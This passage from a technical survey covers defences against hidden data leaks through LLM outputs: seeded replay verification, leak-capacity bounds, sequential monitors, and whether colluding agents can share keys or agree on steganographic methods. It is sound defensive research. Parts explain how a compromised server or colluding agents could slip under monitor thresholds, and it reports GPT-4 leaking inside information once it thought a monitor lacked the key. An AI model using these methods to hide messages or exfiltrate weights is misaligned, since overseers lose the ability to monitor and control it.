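| CoRun, Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds per generation step instead of 19.4; batch-invariant kernels took 88.4 |
| *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
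| Detent, Xin and colleagues | 1.01 to 1.22 times the time per token |

The models, chips and workloads differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The highest figures for SGLang and vLLM come from overloaded servers on which the queue of requests kept growing. Even so, the newest methods have cut the overhead from 100% or more to roughly 5% to 20%. A defender that wants to verify all traffic no longer gains much by making only some requests deterministic. In an online test by Xin and colleagues, Detent made every request deterministic and was still faster than LLM-42 with 2% of requests deterministic.

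Detent needs tuning for the expected traffic, however. With settings tuned for a different workload, one test took more than four times as long.

A deterministic mode may also fail to produce identical results. Qin and colleagues compared models' raw scores bit by bit under different batch sizes, prompt splits and uses of stored results. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every test with both attention kernels they tried, and SGLang's passed with one of its two. On Gemma3-4B, both modes failed in every category under every configuration. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels the feature beta and does not list Gemma 3 among the tested models.

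One of the failures especially complicates verification. A verifier can save compute by feeding the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating the reply again. This check is exact only if the single pass gives the same bits as generating one token at a time. In SGLang's failing configuration on the Llama model, the two matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

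Seeded sampling can also make a reply depend on other users' requests. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded output stayed the same when every request in the batch used temperature sampling, but changed in all twenty tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or another sampling method. With Detent, which accepted only one sampling method in this experiment, all 512 seeded replies matched bit for bit on replay.

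Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and stored results can't affect the output, given certain assumptions about the chip's software. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

None of these methods guarantees the same bits on different hardware or software. Zhao and colleagues exclude other chip architectures, kernel versions, number formats and ways of dividing a model between chips from their guarantee. Rinberg and colleagues want a separate verification server partly so that it can use slower, more secure hardware and software. An exact comparison instead requires that server to match the main one closely, so it might share the flaw that let the attacker in.

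### What greedy decoding does to the text

Removing numerical nondeterminism has little effect on quality, because the model's intended probabilities stay the same. Detent's accuracy on the school maths problems was within about half a percentage point of that of SGLang's deterministic mode, a difference within the margin of error. Greedy decoding, by contrast, removes variation that developers add on purpose.

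*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case against deterministic inference. Models often solve hard problems more reliably if they sample several lines of reasoning and take the most common answer, which is impossible if every attempt is the same. Testing a model with one fixed output per prompt also misses rare but dangerous replies. Once an attacker finds a prompt that gets around a deterministic model's safeguards, that prompt works every time.

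These objections apply to greedy decoding, and to seeded sampling if the operator always uses the same seed. An operator that draws a new seed for each request can still collect ten different solutions, and a verifier with the ten seeds can replay them all.

Reasoning models can also get stuck repeating themselves at temperature zero. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition maths problems to open reasoning models and counted a reply as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its replies, and one with 32 billion in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its replies, and its larger teacher model in 4%. Harder problems generally caused more looping.

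Their explanation is that a model may be unsure which of many steps would make progress, so it spreads its probability thinly among them. Restating a known fact is easy and can become the most likely option. Greedy decoding then picks it repeatedly, while sampling eventually picks something else. Raising the temperature reduces the loops but doesn't correct what the model failed to learn, so the small models' replies were still longer than necessary. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that some loops persist at a temperature of 1, including in commercial models.

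Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). On long documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that temperature zero improved accuracy by one or two percentage points in some cases but produced up to 34 times as many endless replies. The effect was negligible for inputs of 32,000 tokens.

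An operator could add a penalty for repeated text, which is compatible with greedy decoding because it is a fixed rule. In tests at a temperature of 1, *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found that one such penalty cut the share of looping texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%. The texts became more varied, but their judged quality barely changed.

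Deterministic decoding also reduces variety when models rework each other's text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that repeatedly rephrased a sentence with greedy decoding alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling delayed or prevented such cycles.

Greedy decoding can be the better choice for short, structured tasks anyway. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had Phi-4 put structured expressions into words and then recover them. Phi-4 succeeded 35.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 13.9% at temperature 1. An operator could reasonably use greedy decoding for such messages between agents and seeded sampling for reasoning and prose.

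Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, needs sampling because common methods compare different attempts at the same problem. It also benefits from numerical determinism. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them often compute slightly different probabilities, and this mismatch can ruin the training. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the reward in an ordinary run fell from 0.733 to 0.436. With identical arithmetic on both sides and seeded sampling, it reached 0.843, but the run took 18% more time per token. AI developers therefore have a reason unrelated to steganography to accept slower, deterministic inference.

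## How tightly can replaying a response with its recorded seed limit hidden data?

Unless the server and verifier perform identical arithmetic, they will sometimes produce different tokens even when both are honest. Rejecting every mismatch would block a lot of honest traffic, so replay verification needs a tolerance. The number of hidden bits that can still get through depends on how many different replies fall within that tolerance.

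Rinberg and colleagues designed such a scheme to stop a compromised server from leaking a model's weights. It uses a test for single tokens that Karvonen and colleagues developed alongside it. Passing the check is good evidence that the model wrote the reply, but not that the reply contains no hidden data.

### How the scheme works

1. The machine that passes messages between users and the model logs every prompt and reply, together with the seed, the settings and the versions of the model and the code.
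2. A separate verification server picks logged replies at random. The attacker must be unable to predict or influence its choice.
3. The verification server feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the probability of every possible token at every position.
4. It recreates the sampler's random numbers from the seed and scores each token by how plausibly an honest server would have sent it.
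5. It flags tokens whose score falls below a threshold, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The single pass is faster than generating the reply again, and it keeps mismatches from spreading. Suppose the server wrote "the cat sat on" and a fresh replay produced "the cat sat beside". Every later token would continue a different sentence, so one rounding difference would look like a completely different reply. In the single pass, the trusted model reads the text the server sent, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the test at the next.

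Checking replies at random reduces the computation needed when an attacker alters many of them. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, 460 random checks give a 99% chance of examining at least one of them, and 12,460 checks give the same chance of examining at least 100. The number of checks needed depends on the share of altered replies, not on total traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for roughly every 200,000 chips generating text would be enough to catch large-scale theft.

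### Scoring a single token

The scheme uses the seeded sampling described earlier, which is called Gumbel-max sampling because the noise added to the scores follows a Gumbel distribution. The computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate and converts it to noise with the formula

$$g = -\ln(-\ln u)$$

The verifier recreates the same noise from the seed and computes the totals itself. Let $v$ be the token with the highest total in the replay, and $c$ the token that the server sent. The score that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR is the distance between their totals:

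$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

The distance is zero if the two tokens are the same. Both machines add identical noise, so if the response was generated honestly, any difference must come from rounding in the model's scores $z$.

Here is an example with a temperature of 1 and three candidate words:

| Word | Probability | Log probability | Noise from the seed | Total | Distance from the winner |
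|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.600 | −0.51 | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0 |
| large | 0.399 | −0.92 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| tiny | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.20 | −6.71 | 6.60 |

Replaying with this seed gives "big". If the server sent "large", rounding could be the reason, since the scores would only have to shift by 0.11 relative to each other. Rounding could hardly explain "tiny".

With another seed, "large" might be suspicious too. If the noise were 1.50 for "big" and −0.50 for "large", "big" would lead by 2.41. A verifier with the seed would see that the server should have sent "big", even though a monitor without the seed would see nothing odd about "large", which has a probability of 0.4.

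Karvonen and colleagues tested the score on three Llama and Qwen models, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The researchers mainly wanted to catch providers that run a cheaper or faulty version of a model. Token-DiFR needed at most 300 tokens to reliably detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits.

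Token-DiFR was compared with a simpler check that uses no seed and only measures how probable the text is on average. A provider could fool the simpler check by adjusting the temperature until the average came out right, but this did not fool Token-DiFR.

Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues also developed one of these, which needs far fewer tokens to detect compressed weights. But it can't detect a server that changes words, because the server could write any text, feed it through the genuine model and send the resulting fingerprints.

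Rinberg and colleagues turn the distance into a likelihood, meaning the chance that honest rounding would have produced the token under the recorded seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write this fixed-seed likelihood as

$$\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the rounding noise. A matching token scores $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69, and the score falls as the distance grows. With $\sigma = 1$ and a threshold of −5, a token passes if it is no more than about 3.5 behind the winner. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.35. For software that samples with a single random number on a line from 0 to 1, Rinberg and colleagues define a similar score, based on how close that number is to the stretch belonging to the token.

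### How many bits can still get through

Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position $t$. A server that never sends a token outside this set can convey at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits in a reply. This is the earlier limit of $\log_2 N$ bits applied to each token in turn, so it holds however clever the encoding is.

In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding allowed more than one next token at about 2% of positions. If each of these positions has two acceptable tokens, the limit is 0.02 bits of hidden data per token. A 500-token reply can then carry about 10 bits, compared with about 500 without verification.

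The share of open positions depends heavily on the system. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they ran a Llama model on their own machine. In a 500-token reply with two choices at each open position, these shares would allow about 25 bits and 1 bit of hidden data, respectively.

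The 10-bit figure is an average for ordinary prompts and seeds. A guarantee must also cover a server that searches for a reply with unusually many open positions. Rinberg and colleagues therefore prove different limits depending on whether the receiver knows the seed.

Suppose the receiver knows the seed and the verifier rejects any reply of $\ell$ tokens whose probability under honest rounding is below $2^{-\ell\tau}$. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most $2^{\ell\tau}$ replies can pass, and the server can convey at most $\tau$ bits per token. This bound is general, but it only limits the leak to the tolerance the operator chose.

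A low tolerance also causes false alarms, and the theorem gives little help in predicting them. Its formula for the false-alarm rate is

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{|\mathcal{T}|}{2^{\tau}}\right)^{\ell}$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a typical vocabulary, this is below 1 only if $\tau$ is more than about 17 bits, which is enough to let the server send any token it likes. The operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on honest traffic instead.

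**If the receiver doesn't know the seed.** Let $p$ be the share of open positions and $q$ the number of acceptable tokens at each. Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit of

$$(p + \delta)\log_2 q$$

bits per token, apart from a probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of the reply. Here $\delta$ is a small safety margin, unrelated to the Token-DiFR distance. With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$, the limit is just over 0.02, in line with the 10-bit example. It depends on several conditions:

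- The seed has to contain more bits than the reply could carry. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 17 bits each, this means 8,500 bits, or about a kilobyte. A compromised server then can't send the whole seed to its accomplice inside the reply.
- The random numbers for each token have to depend on the text so far, so that the server can't work them all out in advance.
- The server can try only a limited number of alternatives. An operator could enforce this by requiring it to produce tokens at a minimum speed.
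- Open positions have to occur independently of each other, with the same probability everywhere. Rinberg and colleagues say that it is unclear how closely real systems fit this assumption.

A further theorem, numbered 5.2 in their paper, covers a stricter design in which the server must commit to each token before a trusted system releases the random numbers for the next. This should give a tighter limit, but the printed formula doesn't:

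$$\log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$, the formula gives $1 - 0.14 - 0 \approx 0.86$ bits per token, over forty times the limit for the less strict design.

The error seems to come from how the formula treats positions where the server has no choice. It uses their share, 0.98, as the probability that the receiver reads the wrong word. But with only two possible words, a receiver who is wrong 98% of the time can swap every word and be right 98% of the time. At these positions an unknown seed picks the word, so the word would match the server's intended one about half the time by chance. The error rate should therefore be half of 0.98, or 0.49, for which the formula gives about 0.0003 bits per token. This correction covers only the idealised case of two words, so the limit of about 0.02 is safer to use.

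### A terabyte and a key

These limits offer very different protection for large and small secrets. The table assumes that a service generates 250 billion tokens a day and that all of them help carry the stolen data to the attacker's accomplice.

| Hidden bits per token | What the figure represents | Bits in a 500-token reply | Tokens needed for a 128-bit key | Time needed for a terabyte of weights |
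|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A free choice of any token in the vocabulary | 8,500 | 8 | 2 days |
| 1 | The approximate entropy of ordinary text | 500 | 128 | 32 days |
| 0.085 | 0.5% of a free choice | 42 | About 1,500 | About a year |
| 0.02 | Two choices at one position in fifty | 10 | 6,400 | More than four years |

If the attacker can use only 1% of the traffic, each of the times in the last column becomes a hundred times longer.

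Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that model weights are easier to protect than most things thieves want, such as emails or source code, because weights are far larger. A limit on the total data leaving the servers could therefore make stealing them infeasible. A company can't simply cap the text it sends to customers, because that text is its product. Replay verification instead limits how much hidden data the text can carry.

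At the lowest rate in the table, 13 replies of 500 tokens can carry a 128-bit encryption key, and an accomplice could request those in minutes. Random checks would probably miss them. If the verifier examines one reply in 10,000, it has about a 0.13% chance of examining any of the 13. An operator that wants to protect keys, passwords or short instructions therefore has to check every reply, and even then the tolerance lets through about 10 bits per reply.

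### What Rinberg and colleagues measured

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each at a temperature of 1. They counted the tokens that the verifier would have accepted at each position instead of simulating a particular attack. This count gives an upper limit on how much data any attack could hide in a response that the verifier accepts.

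The likelihood score had a flaw. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. Most of these tokens still ranked high among the model's candidates before the sampler added noise. The researchers therefore added this rank as another test and sorted tokens into three classes:

| Class | Likelihood score | Rank before noise | Counted as |
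|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | $\log_2$ of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Among the top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Lower | About 17 bits |

With this combination, responses from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model could carry less than 0.5% of the hidden data that freely chosen tokens could. Stealing the weights would therefore take more than 200 times as long. Longer prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the protection slightly.

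The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01%, while an appendix gives 0.1%, because the two rates describe different tests. The 0.1% appears in an example of how to set a threshold for the likelihood score alone, and is also roughly the share of honest tokens that this score rated worst. The rate below 0.01% is for the combined test and counts only honest tokens classed as dangerous. In the headline results, up to 0.5% of tokens could also be classed as suspicious.

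Both rates are per token, so even a low rate can affect many replies. At 0.01% per token, about one honest 500-token reply in twenty would contain a dangerous token. A service that generates 250 billion tokens a day would produce 25 million dangerous tokens, too many for an operator to investigate individually.

The 200-fold slowdown also depends on a generous baseline, a server that can send any token in the vocabulary. Such a server would produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. An attacker that has to write fluent text might be able to hide only about one bit per token even without the scheme, so a limit of 0.085 bits per token would slow it by a factor of about twelve.

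In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) repeated the measurement on six models and found limits of 0.067 to 0.119 bits per token for ordinary prompts. Four of the six models reached a slowdown of 200 times, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 146. When the attacker could choose the prompts, the slowdown across the six models fell to between 60 and 118 times. Rinberg and colleagues had assumed that an attacker might control the prompts, but measured the limit on ordinary ones and left the effect of hostile prompts open.

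Kezins recommends adjusting the tolerance to the entropy at each position. An operator could also refuse or restrict requests that produce unusually random text, though some customers have good reasons to ask for it, such as generating test data.

The 0.5% figure also holds only if suspicious tokens are as rare as they are in honest traffic. An attacker could send nothing but suspicious tokens, at up to three bits each, without ever sending a dangerous one. To prevent this, an operator has to notice when suspicious tokens become too common. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to combine scores across tokens, users and machines.

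### Adding up evidence over many replies

A patient attacker can keep the mismatches in each reply within normal variation, so the monitor has to look for a small excess over many replies. But a monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every reply will eventually raise a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a method that combines the evidence across replies and limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

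In tests on four models, between 41.2% and 87.2% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, so simply counting such replies wouldn't work well. The monitor therefore also measures the margin, which is the distance between the two highest totals in the replay. Roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched where the margin was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where it was largest.

The monitor checks each reply for a mismatch at a position whose margin is at least a certain threshold. It does this for seven thresholds, starting at zero. The researchers used 125 honest replies to choose the thresholds and another 125 to estimate how often honest replies trigger each one. To be cautious, they used the upper end of a confidence interval for this rate, $q$.

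The monitor keeps a running total of evidence for each margin. The total starts at 1, and each reply multiplies it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the reply triggered the event and 0 if it didn't. The number $\lambda$ works like the size of a bet that the event is more common than it should be. The monitor sets it using only earlier replies, and sets it to zero if those replies show no excess.

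Suppose that honest replies trigger an event 10% of the time, but half of the recent replies have triggered it. The method then sets $\lambda$ to about 4.4. The next reply multiplies the evidence by 5 if it triggers the event and by about 0.56 if it doesn't. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 0.56 \approx 1$$

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If an attack really does trigger the event in half of all replies, then each pair of replies, one with the event and one without, multiplies the evidence by about 2.8. Six such pairs take it past 200.

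The monitor averages the totals for the seven margins and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This threshold is based on Ville's inequality. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no tendency to grow, its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that the first 250 replies gave misleading rates, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is at most 1%.

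They tested the monitor against two kinds of compromised server. These tests concern whether the *server* can use the seed when it alters a reply, whereas the theoretical limits above depend on what the *receiver* knows. An operator can keep the seed from the attacker's software only if sampling runs in a separate, protected component.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatched | Honest replies with a mismatch | Server without the seed: median replies before alarm | Server with the seed: highest rate tested, in bits per token | Share of attacks caught at that rate within 250 replies |
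|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attack by a server without the seed, usually within 15 replies, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker with the seed can place its changes where honest mismatches are common. The monitor still caught these attacks on the two conventional models at higher rates, but it caught almost none on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest replies contained more mismatches.

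Lower rates were harder to detect on the conventional models too. On Llama-3.2-3B, the monitor caught 45.9% of attacks at 0.018 bits per token and none at 0.007. These rates are close to the 0.02 bits in the earlier example, so an attacker that stays within that limit might go unnoticed for a long time.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets could still get out. In their figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 replies contained about 70,000 tokens, so an attacker sending 0.030 bits per token could leak about 2,100 bits without an alarm, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every attack at 0.026 bits per token, but the median attack lasted 85 replies before it was caught and would have leaked nearly 1,000 bits.

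For comparison, the researchers tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous, using the three classes from Rinberg and colleagues. The rule missed every attack by a server without the seed, because all the altered tokens were classed as only suspicious. It also raised a false alarm in nearly every series of 250 honest replies. This fits the reported false-positive rate of 0.01%, at which 70,000 tokens would include about seven classed as dangerous.

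The 1% guarantee depends on conditions that an attacker might break. The prompts, model, hardware and software must all stay as they were during calibration. If users start asking for different kinds of text, honest mismatches could become more common and cause false alarms. The server must also have been honest during calibration, or the monitor would learn to treat an attack as normal. The 1,000 series of replies in each test came from reshuffling the same 250 replies, so they give little evidence of how results would vary between deployments.

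An operator can make the accomplice's work harder by not publishing the probabilities of the top candidate tokens, which the receivers in these tests needed to decode the messages. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, Anthropic's interface doesn't return these probabilities, OpenAI doesn't list them among the features of GPT-5.6, and Google has marked them as deprecated for Gemini 3 models. An attacker could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

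### What verification costs

Checking a small random sample of replies takes very little computation. If a single pass is three to five times faster than generating a reply, checking all traffic would add roughly 20% to 33% to the computation. To stop a leak rather than discover it later, the operator would also have to hold back each reply until it passed, so users could no longer read a reply while the model was still writing it.

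The operator can choose how closely the verifier matches the main servers. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that their standard score detected the smallest faults when the chips and software matched, but missed them when the verifier had to accept honest results from several kinds of chip, because this widened the range of normal mismatches. A verifier that differs from the main servers is less likely to share their flaws, but it therefore needs a larger tolerance, which gives an attacker more room. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could run a copy of the code from before the attacker could have broken in.

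The operator could also make mismatches less frequent. Rinberg and colleagues propose that when several tokens are nearly tied, the server should choose between them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would remove most of the freedom at open positions. Rounding could still affect which tokens count as nearly tied, so some freedom would remain unless the operator also made decoding fully deterministic.

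Verification can also catch bugs unrelated to steganography. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, which put Thai and Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. It went unnoticed for weeks, and routine replay could have revealed it sooner. Providers therefore have a reason to build such a system even if they think weight theft is unlikely.

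### What the operator has to trust

The scheme depends on accurate logs. If a compromised server could send one reply and log another, the verifier would check the wrong text, so a separate machine that handles the outgoing traffic must do the logging. Rinberg and colleagues suggest linking the log entries with cryptographic hashes so that other systems would notice if anyone altered an old entry. They also recommend blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer a logged request.

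The verification server has a copy of the weights, so an attacker could try to steal them from there. But it is easier to protect than the main servers because it only needs to send verdicts, and the operator could block all other outgoing traffic.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace trust in the hardware. They let a server show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved, but producing them is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At that speed, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

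*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies replay to agreements about the use of AI chips in which neither side trusts the other's hardware. All traffic from the chips passes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted messages. The inspecting side then picks outputs at random, and the other side has to show that a permitted calculation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less room the outputs have to carry the results of secret work. Kezins points out that this design has the same weakness when outputs are highly random.

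### Faster sampling and side channels

Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This can make generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Some versions accept a drafted token only if the large model would have picked the same one, but others accept any token that is likely enough. The second kind gives a compromised server more tokens to choose from, unless the verifier also replays the small model's drafts. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods with speculative decoding. Providers that use it would have to either log more information and measure the leak again, or turn it off for traffic they want to verify.

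Smaller differences in software can also make an honest reply look wrong. Some programs skip the random draw when only one candidate token is left. If the verifier makes that draw anyway, its random numbers no longer line up with the server's for the rest of the reply.

Replay checks only the text, so a compromised server could still send information by varying when it delivers each token. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing and other side channels from their proofs and recommend closing them separately, for example by releasing tokens at a steady pace. That pace would have to be slow enough for the server to maintain when it is busy, so users would wait longer for replies at quiet times.

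## Can agents be kept from starting with a shared secret?

Replay verification catches a server that changes an honest model's words, but not two agents that hide messages on purpose. Those agents need a secret to hide messages from a monitor that knows their method, and an operator can try to keep them from starting with a shared one. The operator can withhold secrets it would otherwise hand out, such as a password in both agents' prompts. It can't remove what both models learnt in training, but a monitor with the same knowledge can often guess what the agents would choose.

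### Where a shared secret can come from

| Source | Who could remove it | Can the monitor see it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as a system prompt that both agents receive | Whoever writes the prompts | Yes, if the operator passes the prompts on |
| Shared memory, such as notes that several agents can read | Whoever runs the memory service | Yes, if the service logs every entry |
| Files, such as a confidential report that both agents read | Whoever grants access to the files | Only with clearance to read them |
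| Credentials, such as one access token for both agents | Whoever issues them | Usually not, because operators keep passwords out of logs |
| Training data, such as a passage that both models memorised | The developer, before training | Partly, by questioning a copy of the model |
| Choices that similar agents tend to make alike | Nobody, at least not completely | Yes, by running a similar model in the same situation |

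Credentials are an easily overlooked shared secret. Two agents may both hold the same access token, a long random string that the monitor usually doesn't have, so it would make a good key. An operator can issue each agent its own token, and can also keep tokens out of the agents' prompts by having a separate program attach them to outgoing requests.

Shared secrets are hardest to remove from training data. Motwani and colleagues suggest filtering out material about steganography, but doing this exhaustively is difficult and can make the model worse at other things. It would also leave in passages that don't discuss steganography but could serve as a secret. They argue that further training a model not to use shared knowledge for hidden messages is generally intractable if that knowledge is large or unknown.

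### Secrets that a monitor can guess

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a famous poem that both models have memorized is a poor key, because the monitor can have access to it too.

Suppose two agents take their key from a passage in a published book. With ten million books and a million possible starting points in each, there are $10^{13}$ candidates, about as many as there are 43-bit keys. A computer that tests a billion candidates a second would try them all in under three hours. At the same speed, it would need about $10^{22}$ years to test every 128-bit key.

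The monitor also needs enough hidden data to recognise when it has guessed the right key. If the agents hide only one bit, every candidate key produces a plausible 0 or 1.

So instead of removing a common secret, the operator can give the monitor the same material. If two agents must both read a confidential report, a monitor that can also read it can test keys based on it. An early experiment by Motwani and colleagues suggests why the monitor's access matters. They gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, told it not to share any, and warned it about a monitor. GPT-4 refused to give a user advice based on that information until the researchers gave it knowledge that it shared with the user and thought the monitor lacked.

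### Agreeing on a method and agreeing on a key

Two agents that share a secret key still can't use it to communicate unless they also use the same method, including every setting that affects how the receiver decodes the message. For schemes that sample from a language model, Motwani and colleagues include the sampling temperature among the things both sides must know.

Agents that agree only on a method for hiding messages have little protection, since a monitor that guesses the method can read everything. But if the agents already share a key, or can create one through open exchange, agreeing on a method may be the only step left. An operator that can't rule out a shared key therefore still benefits if the agents can't agree on a method.

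### Choosing alike without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating by looking for an option that stands out, now called a focal point or Schelling point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Many people say 1, 50 or 100.

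The coordination index measures how well this works. It is the chance that two agents drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If $n$ agents choose and $m_a$ of them pick option $a$, then

$$CI = \frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten agents split 6, 3 and 1 among three options. They form $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs, of which $6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 36$ match. The index is 36/90, or 0.4. Random choice would give about 0.33, so these agents do only slightly better than chance.

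If the agents choose a *key* this way, the monitor has the advantage. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an agent picks option $i$, and $p_{\max}$ the probability of the most popular one. Two agents match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max}\sum_i p_i = p_{\max}$$

A monitor that always guesses the most popular option is right about an agent's choice with probability $p_{\max}$, which is at least as high as the chance that the agents match. In the example, 30 of the 36 matching pairs chose the most popular option, so a single guess would expose five-sixths of them. To identify that option, the monitor has to run the same model many times with the same information the agents have.

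Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat the people, but did worse where the obvious answer depended on numerical common sense or local culture. One model did no better when given more time to reason. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list.

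Models coordinate less reliably when no option stands out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can show the animal directly, which guarantees a smaller reward, or try for a larger one by turning on a light as a signal, though the players haven't agreed what the light means. Without an agreement, showing the animal is the better choice, but several leading models used the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each justified its reading as the usual or natural one.

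Telling a model that it was playing with a copy of itself made it play worse. GPT-5.2 had paid to show the animal about 75% of the time, but with this information it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner couldn't tell from the light which animal it was. But *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model usually scored above a standard game-theoretic baseline in two-player games, especially when they had to make the same choice, though larger teams did much worse.

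### How often agents settled on the same scheme

Motwani and colleagues asked two copies of GPT-4 to agree, without communicating, on a way to encode text. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| What the copies had to agree on | Agreement at temperature 0 | Agreement at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a simple scheme | 40% | 56% |
| The steps of a complex scheme | 20% | 16% |
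| Working code | 40% | 22% |

Even at temperature zero, copies of a model didn't always make the same choices, probably because they had slightly different prompts, one describing the sender's task and the other the receiver's. The test also accepted ordinary codes and ciphers, which make a message harder to read but don't hide its existence.

In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test with Claude models. They told each model to plan a hidden channel to a partner it couldn't consult, and to specify every setting the partner would need to match. They collected 100 plans per model in each of eight situations, which differed in whether the scheme had to be undetectable, whether the agents had a shared key or a directory of public keys, and whether the prompt stated what their partner knew.

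The models often chose the same broad type of scheme but rarely the same details. The index for complete agreement was zero in every situation that required an undetectable scheme and close to zero in most of the others. The prompts had already promised the agents a shared key or public keys, so what they lacked was agreement on the exact method.

Small disagreements add up quickly. Suppose two agents choose the same scheme 60% of the time and agree on each of five settings half the time. If these choices are independent, they agree on everything with probability

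$$0.6 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.019$$

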